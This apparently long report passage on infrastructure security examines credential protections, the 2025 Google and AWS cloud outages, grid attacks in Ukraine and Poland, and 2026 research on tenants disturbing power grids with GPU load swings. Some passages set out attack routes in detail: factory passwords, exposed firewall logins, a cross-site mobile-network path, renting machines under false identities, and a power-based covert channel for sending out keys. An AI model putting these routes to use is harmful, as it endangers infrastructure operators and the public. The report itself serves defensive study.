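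Short-lived tokens do not stop a thief who holds the signing key, because the thief can issue new ones. They help more with credentials that customers store on platforms. A credential valid for an hour would have expired days before the heavy use that Wiz observed. But someone tested those keys within half an hour, and a thief who wanted data rather than something to resell could have started copying it immediately.

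Storing a signing key in special hardware can prevent its theft, but not its misuse. It would have kept Microsoft's key out of any crash dump. The Board accepts that traditional hardware may not scale to the largest identity services and suggests other isolated storage for them. Such hardware would not have protected against the Entra ID flaw, because Microsoft's own identity service had signed Mollema's token.

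Using separate keys for each customer or region should limit the damage from a stolen key to that customer or region, provided that services check which key belongs where. Microsoft had separate consumer and enterprise keys in 2023, but the separation failed because that check was missing. Its national clouds have their own signing keys, so Mollema thinks his token would probably not have worked there, though he had no access to test it. He suspects the flaw would still have let one tenant access another within the same national cloud. The Board recommends that a provider use the same library to check tokens in all its services. This makes errors easier to find and fix, but any error that remains will affect every service.

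Google has gone further and relies as much as possible on tokens that it records in a database when it issues them. A service can then reject a token that is missing from the database, even if its signature is valid. To do so, the service must again consult the provider's records, so it loses some independence. The Board notes that this approach does not cover outside companies' applications that accept the provider's logins. It also does not catch a genuine token used in the wrong tenant.

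Amazon and Oracle told the Board that their customers sign each request with their own keys. In Amazon's system, a thief who copies a signed request can only repeat the same action. Stealing the customer's underlying credentials lets the thief do anything the customer has authorized those credentials to do, as the misuse of Bedrock showed, but does not give access to other customers.

Logs help only if providers were already keeping them before the intrusion. The Board wants providers to record all access to customers' business data, including their own, and to keep these logs available free of charge for at least six months. For signing keys, it recommends keeping access records until at least two years after the key expires. Microsoft lacked the records to determine how its key had left its systems. Someone still has to read the logs, and the State Department's rule drew on three years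 of experience with unusual access to mailboxes.

Customers can reduce the damage from a breach at a platform they do not control. After intruders took AI model keys from OpenCode's credential manager on 16 October, some users reported unauthorised charges of more than $1,000. In Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026), Seemant Sehgal, head of the security-testing company BreachLock, recommends using a separate key for each project and setting a spending cap with the model provider. A spending cap does not protect any data that a stolen key can read.

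## Two cloud outages of 2025: how far a control-plane fault spreads

Most of the intruders described so far used only part of the access they had gained, so their cases don't show how much damage an attacker could do through a control plane, or how quickly. Two accidents in 2025 give a better idea. On 12 June, one faulty record caused Google Cloud to reject customers' requests around the world. On 19 and 20 October, an error in an automated system at Amazon Web Services (AWS) disrupted its Northern Virginia region for more than 14 hours. Both companies published detailed accounts of what went wrong.

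Both companies divide their clouds into regions, each a group of data centres in one part of the world. They divide each region into zones meant to fail independently.

### Google Cloud: a faulty record in every region

Programs use Google Cloud by sending requests to its APIs. Before an API answers, a service called Service Control checks that the request is authorised and within the customer's quota. Each region runs its own copy of Service Control, which reads policies from a database in the same region. Because quotas apply worldwide, Google copies every policy change to all regions almost instantly.

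Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a customer's repost of Google's incident report, describes the sequence of events. The passages Willison (2025) quoted from Google's report match the repost. On 29 May, Google added a new quota check to Service Control and rolled it out region by region. The new code could not handle blank fields, but it ran only when a policy called for the new check. No policy did during the rollout, so the faulty code reached every region without causing an error.

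At about 10:45 am Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the database. Every region had a copy within seconds. Service Control read the policy, crashed, restarted and crashed again, and the APIs that depended on it returned errors. In its first short report, Google (2025) listed more than 70 affected cloud products, including identity management, key management, storage and the API for its Gemini models.

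Google's engineers started investigating within two minutes and found the cause within ten. The programmers had included a "red button" switch to turn off the new check. It was ready to use about 25 minutes into the outage and had reached every region by minute 40. Smaller regions recovered first.

One of the largest regions, us-central1, took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. As the copies of Service Control there restarted, they all queried the same database at once and overloaded it. Programs can avoid such a rush by waiting a random, increasing time before each new attempt, but Service Control did not. Google had to slow the restarts and send some of the traffic to other databases. Some products took longer to recover. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), a copy of Google's live updates, puts the whole incident at 7 hours and 27 minutes.

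According to Google, the outage did not affect machines and data streams that were already running. A training job on rented machines could therefore have continued, but it might have failed when saving a checkpoint, because the outage also affected the storage service.

The outage also disabled Google's status page, so Google posted its first notice about an hour late. Some customers also lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud.

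### AWS: an address record with no addresses

The AWS outage began in the system that programs use to find DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs look up its name in DNS, the directory that translates names into network addresses. These addresses change constantly as AWS adds and removes servers, so AWS updates DNS automatically. A program called the Planner writes plans, which are lists of current addresses. Three other programs, called Enactors, each run in a separate zone and independently copy the latest plan into DNS, so if one fails, the others can continue.

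AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how two Enactors interfered with each other:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans. A second Enactor applied one of them and began deleting plans that were much older.
3. The first Enactor, whose check was now out of date, wrote its old plan over the newer one.
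4. The second Enactor deleted that old plan, which removed every address for DynamoDB in the region.

The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to correct it by hand. The outage started at 11:48 pm Pacific time. Engineers found the cause 50 minutes later and restored the addresses at 2:25 am. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could use those copies throughout, though the copies fell out of sync with Northern Virginia.

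Most of the disruption came after this repair. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, uses a management program that holds a temporary record, called a lease, on each physical server. The program needs DynamoDB to renew each lease every few minutes, so many leases expired during the outage. Virtual machines already running continued normally, but AWS could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

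When DynamoDB came back, the management program tried to renew leases across the whole region. There were so many leases that attempts expired before finishing and went back into the queue, adding to the load. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 am, engineers limited incoming work and began restarting some of the management program's hosts to clear their queues. Every server had a lease again by 5:28 am.

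New machines could now start, but the overload moved to the system that configures their network connections. Its large backlog left many new machines without a working connection at first. Load balancers, which distribute requests among servers, tested these machines too early, removed them as faulty and restored them after the next successful test. This extra work slowed the tests, and the delays triggered an automatic failover that took healthy capacity out of service. Engineers turned off the failover at 9:36 am. EC2 was working normally by 1:50 pm, more than 11 hours after they had fixed the original fault.

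### Why only one outage went global

Google ran Service Control separately in each region but gave every region the same policy data. The empty DNS record at AWS applied to DynamoDB in only one region.

AWS had chosen this separation long before. *Looking back at 10 years of compartmentalization at AWS* (2018), a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer, explains that AWS considered a seamless global network when it planned its second region. AWS rejected the idea because errors could spread between regions, so it ran a full copy of each service in each region.

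Google had a practical reason to copy its policy data to every region almost instantly. If a new quota took an hour to reach them all, a customer could exceed it in the regions that still had the old one. Google has decided to copy such data in stages from now on, leaving time to detect errors, even where the business needs near-instant copying.

AWS regions are not fully independent either. AWS's *Global services* lists several services whose control plane runs in only one region. Northern Virginia hosts the control planes for IAM, which manages identities and permissions, and for Route 53, the company's DNS service. If Northern Virginia fails, existing permissions still work in other regions, but customers may be unable to change them.

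This dependence extended the October outage beyond the region. For about an hour and a half, customers of Redshift, AWS's data warehouse, could not run queries with IAM user credentials in any region, because Redshift looked up users' groups in Northern Virginia. Some customers could not sign in to the management website for other regions. The effects elsewhere were still much smaller than in Northern Virginia. One reason may be the improvements made after a major outage in 2023, which The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* credits with helping to contain this one.

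### Outages that reached AI workloads

An OpenAI outage on 26 November 2025 is a closer parallel for AI clusters. According to IncidentHub's *Major Cloud Outages of 2025*, OpenAI globally changed the labels on its Kubernetes namespaces, and the control planes of some of its GPU clusters failed, disrupting ChatGPT and OpenAI's APIs. As at Google in June, one change reached many clusters that might otherwise have failed separately.

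In 2026, a power failure at Google showed how losing one zone can affect its neighbours. On 20 October, a cable fault cut power to a British data centre. The generators did not start because their controllers detected voltage on a second cable, which was live but disconnected for repairs. The backup controller ran the same logic as the main one, so it did not start them either. The batteries ran out within minutes.

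The region's two other zones still had power, but Google Cloud (2026) reported that workloads moving to them used up their spare capacity. Control planes serving the whole region also waited for responses from components in the zone without power. Google listed Vertex AI Prediction, which runs customers' AI models, among the services affected outside that zone. The main disruption lasted 6 hours and 8 minutes, and Google found no effect beyond the region.

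The neocloud Nebius had a similar problem after a power failure on 10 March 2026. Its *Incident post-mortem analysis* reports that some machines came back before the control services that were needed to restart their workloads. Staff restored many services in parallel, but it would have been better to start with the ones that others depended on.

Other failures in 2026 hit AI services directly but are less informative about control planes. On 27 February, customers using Gemini models through Google's global endpoint and several US regions received errors for up to about an hour and 45 minutes, according to Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2026). ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Microsoft's Azure all had outages on the morning of 3 September, but a common cause was only speculation, according to RTTNews' *ChatGPT, Claude And Grok Hit Outages At The Same Time* (2026). *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages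 Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that a global Microsoft outage in November also affected OpenAI. It attributes the year's major outages mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems, and less to cyberattacks.

### How engineers limit the spread

In a staged rollout, engineers install a change on a few machines, check the result and then continue with larger groups. AWS's *Static stability using Availability Zones* describes starting with a single machine, then moving to a fraction of the servers. For EC2, AWS also deploys each change to different zones in a region on different days.

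Staged rollout works only if every dangerous change goes through it. Google rolled out its new code in stages, but not the policy that triggered the fault. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, made a similar mistake in November 2025. A change to database permissions produced an oversized file, which spread across its network and crashed the software that read it. Cloudflare's *Code Orange Fail Small complete* describes a new system that applies staged rollout, monitoring and automatic reversal to configuration as well.

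A staged rollout also has to exercise the changed code. In *OpenAI Kubernetes incident*, which discusses an earlier outage, Ahmet guessed that OpenAI had tested a change for only about half an hour before releasing it globally. He recommended updating one region at a time and waiting 30 to 60 minutes between batches. Waiting would not have helped Google, because its faulty code was live for two weeks without processing a policy that used it.

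Another approach is to divide a service into cells, independent copies that share no data and each serve some of the customers. AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* compares them to the watertight compartments of a ship. AWS's *REL10-BP03 Use bulkhead architectures* calculates that if one of ten equally busy cells fails, 90% of requests are unaffected. But the cells must actually be separate. In Google's October 2026 outage, the API management product Apigee X was supposed to keep one copy of its data in each of three zones. A scheduling error had put two of the copies in the zone that lost power, and the remaining copy could not continue alone.

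Static stability means a system continues its existing work when something it depends on fails. An EC2 server stores the information it needs to route its own traffic, so it can do so without querying the control plane. If the control plane fails, the server stops receiving updates about new machines and security rules, but its existing connections keep working.

A statically stable service also needs spare capacity before anything fails. With three zones, AWS runs each at about two-thirds of its tested load, so that any two can carry all the work. This requires 50% more capacity than the work needs, which is expensive when the capacity is GPUs. The spare capacity also helps a single synchronous training job less, because the job can't simply continue with two-thirds of its workers. The job may keep running without its scheduler, but only until a node fails and the scheduler has to allocate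 another.

Expiring credentials also limit how long work can keep running during an outage. During the AWS outage, some Redshift clusters could not renew their credentials. An automatic process tried to replace their machines, but EC2 could not start new ones, and the last of these clusters did not recover until 4:05 am on 21 October. Short credential lifetimes protect against theft, but they also make running work stop sooner when the identity service fails.

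Shuffle sharding protects customers from a failure caused by one of them. Suppose a customer sends a request that crashes any worker that handles it. If every worker serves every customer, the request can crash them all, one after another. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* gives an example with eight workers. If AWS divides them into four fixed pairs, the customer can crash only one pair, but a quarter of customers depend on that pair.

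With shuffle sharding, each customer still gets two workers, but the pairs can overlap. There are

8 × 7 / 2 = 28

possible pairs. If the service assigns them at random, the chances for any other customer are as follows:

| Workers shared with the customer who causes the crash | Probability | Expected number among 280 other customers |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1/28, or about 4% | 10 |
| One | 12/28, or about 43% | 120 |
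| None | 15/28, or about 54% | 150 |

Ten customers lose both workers, compared with 70 under the fixed pairs. The 120 who lose one can continue if their programs retry with the other and it can handle the load. The service has still lost a quarter of its workers. The chance that two customers share all their workers falls quickly as the pool of workers grows. Route 53 assigns each customer's domain four of 2,048 virtual name servers, which allows about 730 billion combinations, and ensures that no two domains share more than two.

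Shuffle sharding improves availability, but it can make data theft worse. An intruder who takes over both of one customer's workers could reach the data of every customer who uses either of them. In the example, that is 46% of the other customers (13 in 28), compared with 25% under fixed pairs. Shuffle sharding also doesn't protect against a control plane that sends the same faulty configuration to all eight workers.

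### From accidents to attacks

An attacker with the same access could do at least as much damage as these outages did. Anyone able to write to Google's policy database could have caused the same global failure. The record spread across regions within seconds, too quickly for anyone to intervene, which is an example of what Perrow calls tight coupling.

An attacker could also avoid some of the safeguards that limit accidents. Operators need a fast way to make emergency changes, and Google's red button took only about 15 minutes to reach every region once it was ready. Someone who took over such a route could bypass the normal rollout stages. Separate regions also offer less protection against an attacker who can repeat the attack in each one. After its outage, AWS turned off the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the flaw, although the accident had happened in only one region.

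Recovery tools are another likely target. AWS had to repair some internal tools before it could continue its recovery, and Google could not use its own status page. These problems were side effects of the faults, but an attacker could disable such tools first and interfere again whenever the engineers made progress.

Running machines survived both outages, but they might not survive an intruder taking over the control plane. Static stability protects them when the control plane stops responding. It doesn't prevent an intruder from shutting them down with the same commands that customers and operators need to stop them.

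However, the outages don't show how hard it is to gain that control. The faulty policy entered through a system that already had permission to change Google's data, and the Enactors already had permission to change AWS's DNS records. An attacker would first have to steal such permissions or find a flaw that grants them. Even at Hugging Face, where a shared credential helped the agents, getting them took hours. Frequent outages are therefore not evidence that attacks with the same reach are easy or likely.

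A deliberate outage would probably take longer to repair than an accidental one of the same size. Google's engineers found the cause in ten minutes and could trust the fix once it worked. After an attack, they would also have to make sure the intruder was gone.

Several of the engineering fixes can still help against attackers if operators treat them as security boundaries. Each cell, like each cluster, needs its own credentials. Operators also need to enforce staged rollout through a system that the person making the change cannot override alone, even in an emergency.

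One of Google's planned repairs is to make Service Control "fail open", so that it still lets requests through if one of its checks breaks. The risk depends on which check breaks. With a quota check, the worst result is probably that some customers use more than their share for a while. If a permissions check also failed open, an attacker who could crash it could then make requests without permission.

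## Power grids: segmented control over a shared physical system

Power companies segment their control systems, much as cloud engineers divide a service into cells. Attackers crossed some of these boundaries in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016 and in Poland in 2025, but the outages they caused were local and lasted hours at most.

### Levels, zones and conduits

Engineers often describe an industrial control system with the Purdue model, which researchers at Purdue University developed around 1990. The model sorts equipment by its distance from the physical process.

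| Level | What it contains | Example in a power grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The physical process, with its sensors and moving parts | Circuit breakers and turbines |
| 1 | Controllers that read the sensors and operate the equipment | Protection relays, which disconnect faulty lines |
| 2 | Software and screens for supervising the controllers | The operator's display |
| 3 | Systems that support a whole site | Engineers' computers and records of past measurements |
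| 4 and 5 | The company's business networks | Email and billing |

In a well-built system, traffic passes only between neighbouring levels, and many companies add a buffer network between levels 3 and 4. An intruder who infects an office computer must then take several more steps to reach a circuit breaker.

IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial security, is more flexible. Under it, the owner groups equipment with similar security needs into zones. Zones may communicate only through conduits, which are defined connections with their own controls. The owner assesses the risk to each zone and sets a target security level for it. Level 1 protects against accidental or casual misuse, and level 4 protects against attackers with specialist skills and extensive resources.

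The difference between the Purdue model and IEC 62443 matters to a company with many similar sites. The controllers at two wind farms are on the same Purdue level, and the model gives little guidance on traffic between them. Under IEC 62443, the owner can put each farm in its own zone and control the connection between them. But a firewall or another device still has to block the unwanted traffic, and whoever controls that device decides what crosses between the zones.

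### Ukraine, 2015: three companies in one afternoon

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine. CISA's alert *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* reports that the three attacks took place within 30 minutes of each other. It relies on interviews with the companies' staff because the US investigators could not review the technical evidence themselves. The US government has since attributed the attacks to the Russian state.

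*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (SANS and E-ISAC, 2016) reports that the intruders had prepared for at least six months. They sent infected documents to office staff, stole passwords from the business networks and used them to enter the control networks through the companies' remote-access connections. Those connections apparently required no second login step, so stolen passwords were enough to cross the boundary that the Purdue model puts between office and control systems.

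SANS and E-ISAC conclude that the malware found at the companies could not have caused the outages. Several people opened the circuit breakers remotely, using the companies' own control software or remote-access tools. The intruders therefore had to break into each company, learn how its system worked and have people ready to operate it at the agreed time.

The intruders saved work in two ways. They used the same general approach at all three companies, adapting the details to each one's defences, and within each company they could open breakers at many substations through a central control system. Kyivoblenergo, one of the three, lost 30 substations for three hours. Because the companies were separate, the intruders had to carry out three intrusions, but they did not need a separate intrusion for each substation.

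The intruders also tried to delay the repair. They wiped computers and disabled the converters that connect substations to the control centre. They scheduled the backup power for some servers to switch off, and flooded one company's call centre with calls so that customers could not report outages. Power still came back within hours, because staff switched to manual operation and could close the breakers without the control network. Manual operation took more labour and left the companies less flexibility, and two months later all three were still running their networks under constraints.

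Operators of AI clusters have no comparable fallback. They can repair a server by hand, but they can't schedule jobs or coordinate thousands of GPUs that way.

After the attack, CISA recommended a stricter kind of conduit for control systems that only need to send measurements out: a data diode, which physically limits data to one direction. CISA prefers this to a read-only setting in software, which an intruder may be able to change. A data diode suits a substation better than a training cluster, whose machines must constantly exchange data in both directions. CISA also advises owners to prepare for a control system that is actively working against safe operation, not only for one that has stopped.

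### Ukraine, 2016: one substation and reusable software

A year later, attackers cut power at a single transmission substation near Kyiv. Transmission lines carry power in bulk to the distributors, so one substation can matter more than many of the smaller ones attacked in 2015.

US-CERT's *CrashOverride Malware* (2017), another US government alert, relays findings by the security companies ESET and Dragos on a new and highly capable platform for attacking industrial control systems, reportedly used in Ukraine in 2016. The software could issue commands in the standard protocols of grid equipment, which automated the switching, so nobody had to operate the control-room screens by hand. Because many grids use the same protocols, the attackers could in principle have reused most of their work elsewhere.

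The attackers still had to find out which devices the substation contained and how to address them, so automation reduced the work of reconnaissance much less than the work of carrying out the attack. The attack showed that attackers no longer needed a person at the keyboard for every substation, but because it hit only one site, it is unclear whether the software would have worked equally well on ten. Engineers switched to manual control and restored power in a little over an hour.

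### Poland, 2025: thirty sites with the same weaknesses

On 29 December 2025, in cold and snowy weather, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. *Energy Sector Incident Report*, the fullest account, by Poland's national incident-response team, CERT Polska, found that the attackers wanted only to destroy and asked for no ransom.

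Each farm connects to the grid through a normally unstaffed substation, where a controller passes measurements and commands between the farm and the regional distribution company. The attackers damaged these controllers, so the distribution companies could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely. The farms kept generating power because they did not need continuous instructions, like the cloud servers that kept running when their control plane failed.

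The attackers also had enough access to interrupt generation. CERT Polska reports that even losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. The farms' small share of the supply therefore limited the harm, as did their ability to run unattended.

The attackers had to enter every substation and damage its devices one by one, but the sites had much in common:

- Every site had the same make of firewall, with a remote login that was open to the internet and required no second step.
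- Many controllers and network devices still had their factory passwords.
- Companies in the industry often reuse accounts and passwords across sites, so one stolen password may have opened several firewalls. CERT Polska could not confirm this, because the attackers had erased the firewalls' logs.

These similarities let the attackers automate at least part of the destruction within each substation, but the automation was of little use without a working password. Some of the operators' computers had a different administrator password from the usual one, which the attackers failed to guess. The separate password was enough to keep those computers undamaged, even though the attackers already controlled the network. The number of such cases is unknown.

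Segmentation within the substations protected much less. Many substations had separate virtual networks, but the attackers had administrator rights on the firewall that kept them apart. They could use an account with access to every segment or give themselves one. Similarly, anyone who can reconfigure the switches in NVIDIA's reference cluster can undo its segmentation.

Security features that might have slowed the attackers were often switched off. Some controllers could verify the maker's signature on new software, but nobody had enabled the check. Even with the check enabled, an attacker could have bypassed it through a flaw that the maker fixed only in a later version. On certain relays, the attackers used a factory account that would have been disabled automatically if the installers had followed the maker's instructions.

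At the large heat plant, the attackers took over the directory that manages the plant's Windows accounts and settings and used it to send a file-wiping program to computers across the company. The program had started on more than 100 machines when security software detected changes to decoy files and stopped it. A second attempt, with a modified program, also failed. The attackers could reach so many machines at once because the company managed them centrally, but the company had been able to install its security software just as widely.

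That software did not cover every route. The attackers also used the remote console of at least one server to boot it from their own disk image and overwrite parts of its disks. A BMC gives similar access, and security software installed in a server's operating system can't act when the server boots a different operating system.

CERT Polska links the infrastructure used in the attacks to Static Tundra, a group associated with Russia's FSB security service. According to The Hacker News (2026), ESET and Dragos attributed the activity to a different group with moderate confidence. The disagreement doesn't affect the findings about how the attackers moved.

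### From a wind farm to a heat plant

In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* described another attack on 29 December. The attackers targeted a smaller plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people, reaching it from one of the wind farms. The two sites had equipment belonging to different owners and served different purposes, but both used a private mobile network managed by the regional distribution company.

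The distribution company required its systems and the farm's controller to communicate through a serial link, which carries a narrow range of messages and is therefore hard to use as a route into the company's network. The farm complied, but the mobile router on that link also had an ordinary network port for its administrators, for which the company had set no rules. At the farm, this port was connected to the network behind the firewall that the attackers had taken over.

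After logging in to the router, the attackers could reach the private mobile network. It allowed any connected device to contact any other, although the farms and plants needed to communicate only with the distribution company. On it, the attackers found a controller at the heat plant that still had its factory password and was connected to the plant's control network. CERT Polska believes this was the first real attack to use such a route. It surveyed companies with similar networks and found that the same configuration was common in Poland.

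Much of the attackers' work inside the plant was again specific to that site. They spent a week exploring the network and failed to log in to its firewall. On 29 December they stopped several industrial controllers, which shut down a steam turbine and the process water treatment. They also disabled ten network devices, apparently with the same automated method they had used at the farms. Some attempts on motor drives failed, probably because the attackers did not know how the plant had configured them.

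About half an hour after the shutdown, while the attackers were still in the network, the plant's staff began resetting the controllers and reloading saved copies of their programs. Customers lost neither heat nor electricity, but resetting the controllers deleted their logs.

The staff first thought that contractors working at the plant had made a mistake, and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew about the other incidents. An attack on companies that run separate systems can look like an isolated fault to each of them, so somebody has to compare their reports.

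CERT Polska recommends that operators of private mobile networks block connections between devices that don't need to communicate. It also advises plant operators to treat such a network like the internet if they can't verify how it is set up. They should then allow only the connections the plant needs, monitor those connections, and close the administrative pages on any device that the network can reach.

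### Ten sites and one controller

A simple calculation shows what separate control gains. Suppose a company has ten sites and an attack on any one of them succeeds with probability 0.5. If the sites fall independently, the probability that all ten fall is

0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024,

or about once in 1,000 attempts. If one controller governs all ten and an attack on it succeeds with probability 0.5, all ten fall half the time. The expected loss is five sites in both cases. Separation on its own does not reduce the average damage, but it makes a total loss about 500 times less likely.

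| Arrangement | Expected sites lost | Chance of losing none | Chance of losing all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| One controller for all sites | 5 | 50% | 50% |
| Ten independent sites | 5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Separate sites with a 10% chance of a shared password | 5 | 0.3% | 10% |

With independent sites, the company will almost certainly lose something, whereas with one controller it loses nothing half the time. It may still prefer the frequent partial losses, because it can move staff and spare parts from the working sites to the others.

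The last row shows how quickly the advantage disappears when the sites are not fully independent. It assumes a 10% chance that the attackers hold one password that opens every site. In the other 90% of cases, each site falls independently with probability 4/9, which keeps the expected loss at five. The chance of losing all ten is then

0.1 + 0.9 × (4/9)¹⁰ ≈ 0.1003.

Almost all of this comes from the shared password. It makes a total loss about 100 times more likely than if the sites were independent, even though the attackers have only a one-in-ten chance of having it. Using the same make of firewall with an unpatched flaw at every site, or letting one contractor log in everywhere, would have the same effect. At the Polish heat plant, one of the account names the attackers tried was associated with a company that installs remote-control systems at renewable energy sites.

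The Polish attack is evidence that real sites are far from independent. It can't provide a figure for the model, though, because CERT Polska counted the sites the attackers damaged, but nobody has published how many others they tried and failed to enter.

Separate sites also give less protection against patient attackers. The figure of 1 in 1,024 applies to a single attempt at all ten sites. If attackers keep their access to every site they have entered and retry the rest, with a 0.5 probability of success at each site in each round, the chance that they hold all ten after *k* rounds is (1 − 0.5ᵏ)¹⁰, which reaches 52% after four rounds. They can then damage all the sites on one day, as the attackers in Ukraine did after months of preparation. Separate sites therefore need monitoring that can find an intruder between rounds.

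The calculation also assumes that the single controller is as easy to attack as one site, but a company might defend one controller much better than ten unstaffed substations. If an attack on the controller succeeded only 5% of the time, the expected loss would drop from five sites to half a site. Attackers would still take all ten sites in 5% of attacks, about 50 times as often as with independent sites. A company that can easily recover from a total loss might reasonably choose the central controller, but one that can't should be more cautious.

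### One grid behind separate controls

Even sites with completely separate controls affect each other through the grid. Generators on a connected grid have to match demand from moment to moment. When one drops out, the frequency of the current falls across the grid and the others have to make up the difference within seconds. If they can't, protection relays disconnect customers or equipment to prevent damage. The power then takes other routes, which may overload in turn.

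A power company therefore has to plan for losing some of its sites as well as all of them. Suppose the grid in the example can cope with losing six sites but not seven. With one controller, an attack still causes a collapse half the time. With ten independent sites, seven or more fail with probability 176/1,024, or about 17%. Separate control then makes a collapse about three times less likely, compared with about 500 times if the grid collapsed only when all ten sites failed.

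In Perrow's terms, segmentation loosens the coupling between the control systems but not between the generators and lines they control. Operators deal with the physical coupling by keeping spare generating capacity ready and limiting how much the grid depends on any one plant. The Polish grid had enough margin for 30 farms that day, but it might not have had enough for a much larger group of sites with the same firewalls and passwords.

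The physical connection also gives outsiders some influence over the grid without access to any of its control systems. Anyone who can switch a large load on and off can change the balance of supply and demand. A data centre is such a load, and in a shared one, the tenants' programs cause much of the variation in demand.

### AI workloads as a disturbance

GPUs draw much more power when they compute than when they wait for data. In synchronous training they tend to compute at the same time and wait at the same time, so a whole cluster's power demand can rise and fall with each step. Two papers in 2026 examined whether a malicious tenant could use these swings to disturb the power supply. In both papers, the attacker rents GPUs like any other customer, so it doesn't need to break into the data centre or the grid.

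Ji, Pan and Xu (2026), in *Bit2Watt*, measured how programs without special privileges could vary the power use of six GPU models, then tested how a room with about 100 GPUs reacted to changes in supply voltage. Changing the voltage by more than 10% altered the room's power use by only about 1%. Since power is voltage times current, equipment that holds its power steady must draw more current when the voltage falls, whereas a simple electric heater would draw less. The extra current can lower the voltage further, so a large group of GPUs can make an existing disturbance worse.

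Solar panels and batteries connect to the grid through inverters, electronic converters that respond to disturbances through software rather than the inertia of a heavy spinning generator. Ji and colleagues found that a test inverter was especially sensitive to certain fast disturbances. They also built a small grid of about 8 kilowatts, with emulated solar panels, household appliances and workstations containing six GPUs. The workstations' power supplies absorbed much of the fastest variation in the GPUs' power draw, but the backup power unit converted part of the variation into slower distortion and passed it to the supply. The voltage ripple inside the unit rose from 0.45% to 2.82%, above the recommended limit.

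The larger effects are all simulated. In a model of a 1-megawatt local grid with 90% of its power from inverter-based sources, current distortion reached 46.8%, compared with a guideline of 13%, and oscillations grew instead of dying out. Ji and colleagues describe the distortion as about 20% more than without an attack, which would put their simulated grid above the guideline before any attack. They also assumed that all the GPUs acted in perfect unison, but found in a separate check that timing errors would weaken the effect and that more GPUs could make up for the loss.

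In their most dramatic result, a disturbance to 2% of the load in a model of the European transmission network led to the loss of 81% of the load. On a grid of that size, 2% is several gigawatts, more than any one data centre draws. The simulation supports the general point that a local disturbance can spread through protective disconnections. It doesn't establish that a tenant could cause the first disturbance, nor can an experiment with six GPUs.

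A disturbance could also return to the data centre, where extra heat or current can trigger the protection of electrical equipment, shutting down servers and interrupting their jobs. Ji and colleagues calculated this risk from standard protection curves but did not report a shutdown in their tests. They also showed that a program can transmit data by varying a GPU's power use, which a nearby antenna picked up with more than 99% accuracy. The rate was about 100 bits a second, far too slow for model weights but fast enough to send a cryptographic key in a few seconds from a machine with no network connection.

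In *Rented Oscillations*, Alexakis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) doubt that the fast power variations in *Bit2Watt* would travel far, because a data centre's power electronics absorb most of them. They studied slower swings, which pass through this equipment more easily. Their attacker rents many machines under false identities to get around the limits on each customer, then synchronises inefficient but otherwise ordinary training jobs across them.

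With permission, the researchers tested the idea on one of the world's 20 largest supercomputers, using some of its ordinary processors because its GPUs were not yet available. At a laboratory about a kilometre away, on the same substation, the voltage swung in time with the jobs by 0.2 volts, which is about a thousandth of a 230-volt supply and harmless in itself. The researchers controlled only a small share of the machine, which also has batteries and flywheels to smooth its demand. The test confirms that coordinated jobs can have a measurable effect outside the building, but not that they can endanger a grid.

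Alexakis and colleagues also used simulation to study that question. In a standard test grid with a 420-megawatt data centre, large swings in demand pushed the generators' automatic controls to their limits. The controls could then no longer damp the oscillation, which became much larger than a simpler model predicted. The generators remained stable, but such a sustained oscillation could cause their operators to reduce output or disconnect them.

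Such swings can also arise without an attacker. In the model of a shared data centre, the fluctuations of many unrelated jobs largely cancelled out, and total demand varied by 12% of its average. When three large, uncoordinated jobs with similar rhythms accounted for 40% of demand, total demand varied by 29%. An operator therefore can't infer from an oscillation that somebody intended it.

### Finding and staggering the jobs

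Alexakis and colleagues propose a way to find the jobs responsible. For each job *i*, the operator compares the variation in total demand with what it would have been without that job. If *p* is the job's deviation from its own average power and *q* is the deviation of all the other jobs together, the job's contribution over a period of observation is

Δ*E*ᵢ = ∫ *p*² d*t* + 2 ∫ *p* *q* d*t*.

The first term measures how much the job varies on its own. The second is positive if the job tends to rise and fall with the others and negative if it offsets them. A job with large swings may therefore be harmless or even useful, depending on its timing. In a simulated data centre of 5,040 machines, the method ranked all 3,455 machines in the three large jobs above all the others. It identifies which jobs cause the oscillation, but the operator decides what to do about them.

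The operator can then stagger the jobs using the proposed program, which slows them slightly to a common rhythm and delays some so that one computes while another waits. To test this, the researchers connected 20 real computers, drawing about 9 kilowatts in total, to a simulation of the Saudi transmission network and scaled up their demand to represent a 1-gigawatt data centre. Staggering the jobs reduced the oscillation in demand by 84% and the resulting frequency oscillation at a generator by 70%. In a separate simulation of two data centres in different cities, staggering reduced voltage oscillations by about 60% at the typical site between them and kept 96.8% of the computing throughput.

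The method works less well with jobs whose timing is irregular. It kept its full effect when timing varied by up to 3%, but at 10% it removed only 40% to 50% of the oscillation's energy. The researchers also suggest requiring tenants to declare training jobs in advance, so that the operator can recognise undeclared ones from their power use.

Ji and colleagues recommend a combination of monitoring and physical protection. Operators could look for GPUs that change their activity together and verify the integrity of training programs and job schedulers. Batteries, supercapacitors and filters could absorb the variations in power before they reach the grid. The paper doesn't test these defences in combination. In its detection tests, ordinary data-centre monitoring, which averages power over time, detected the attack poorly, and dedicated electrical sensors did much better.

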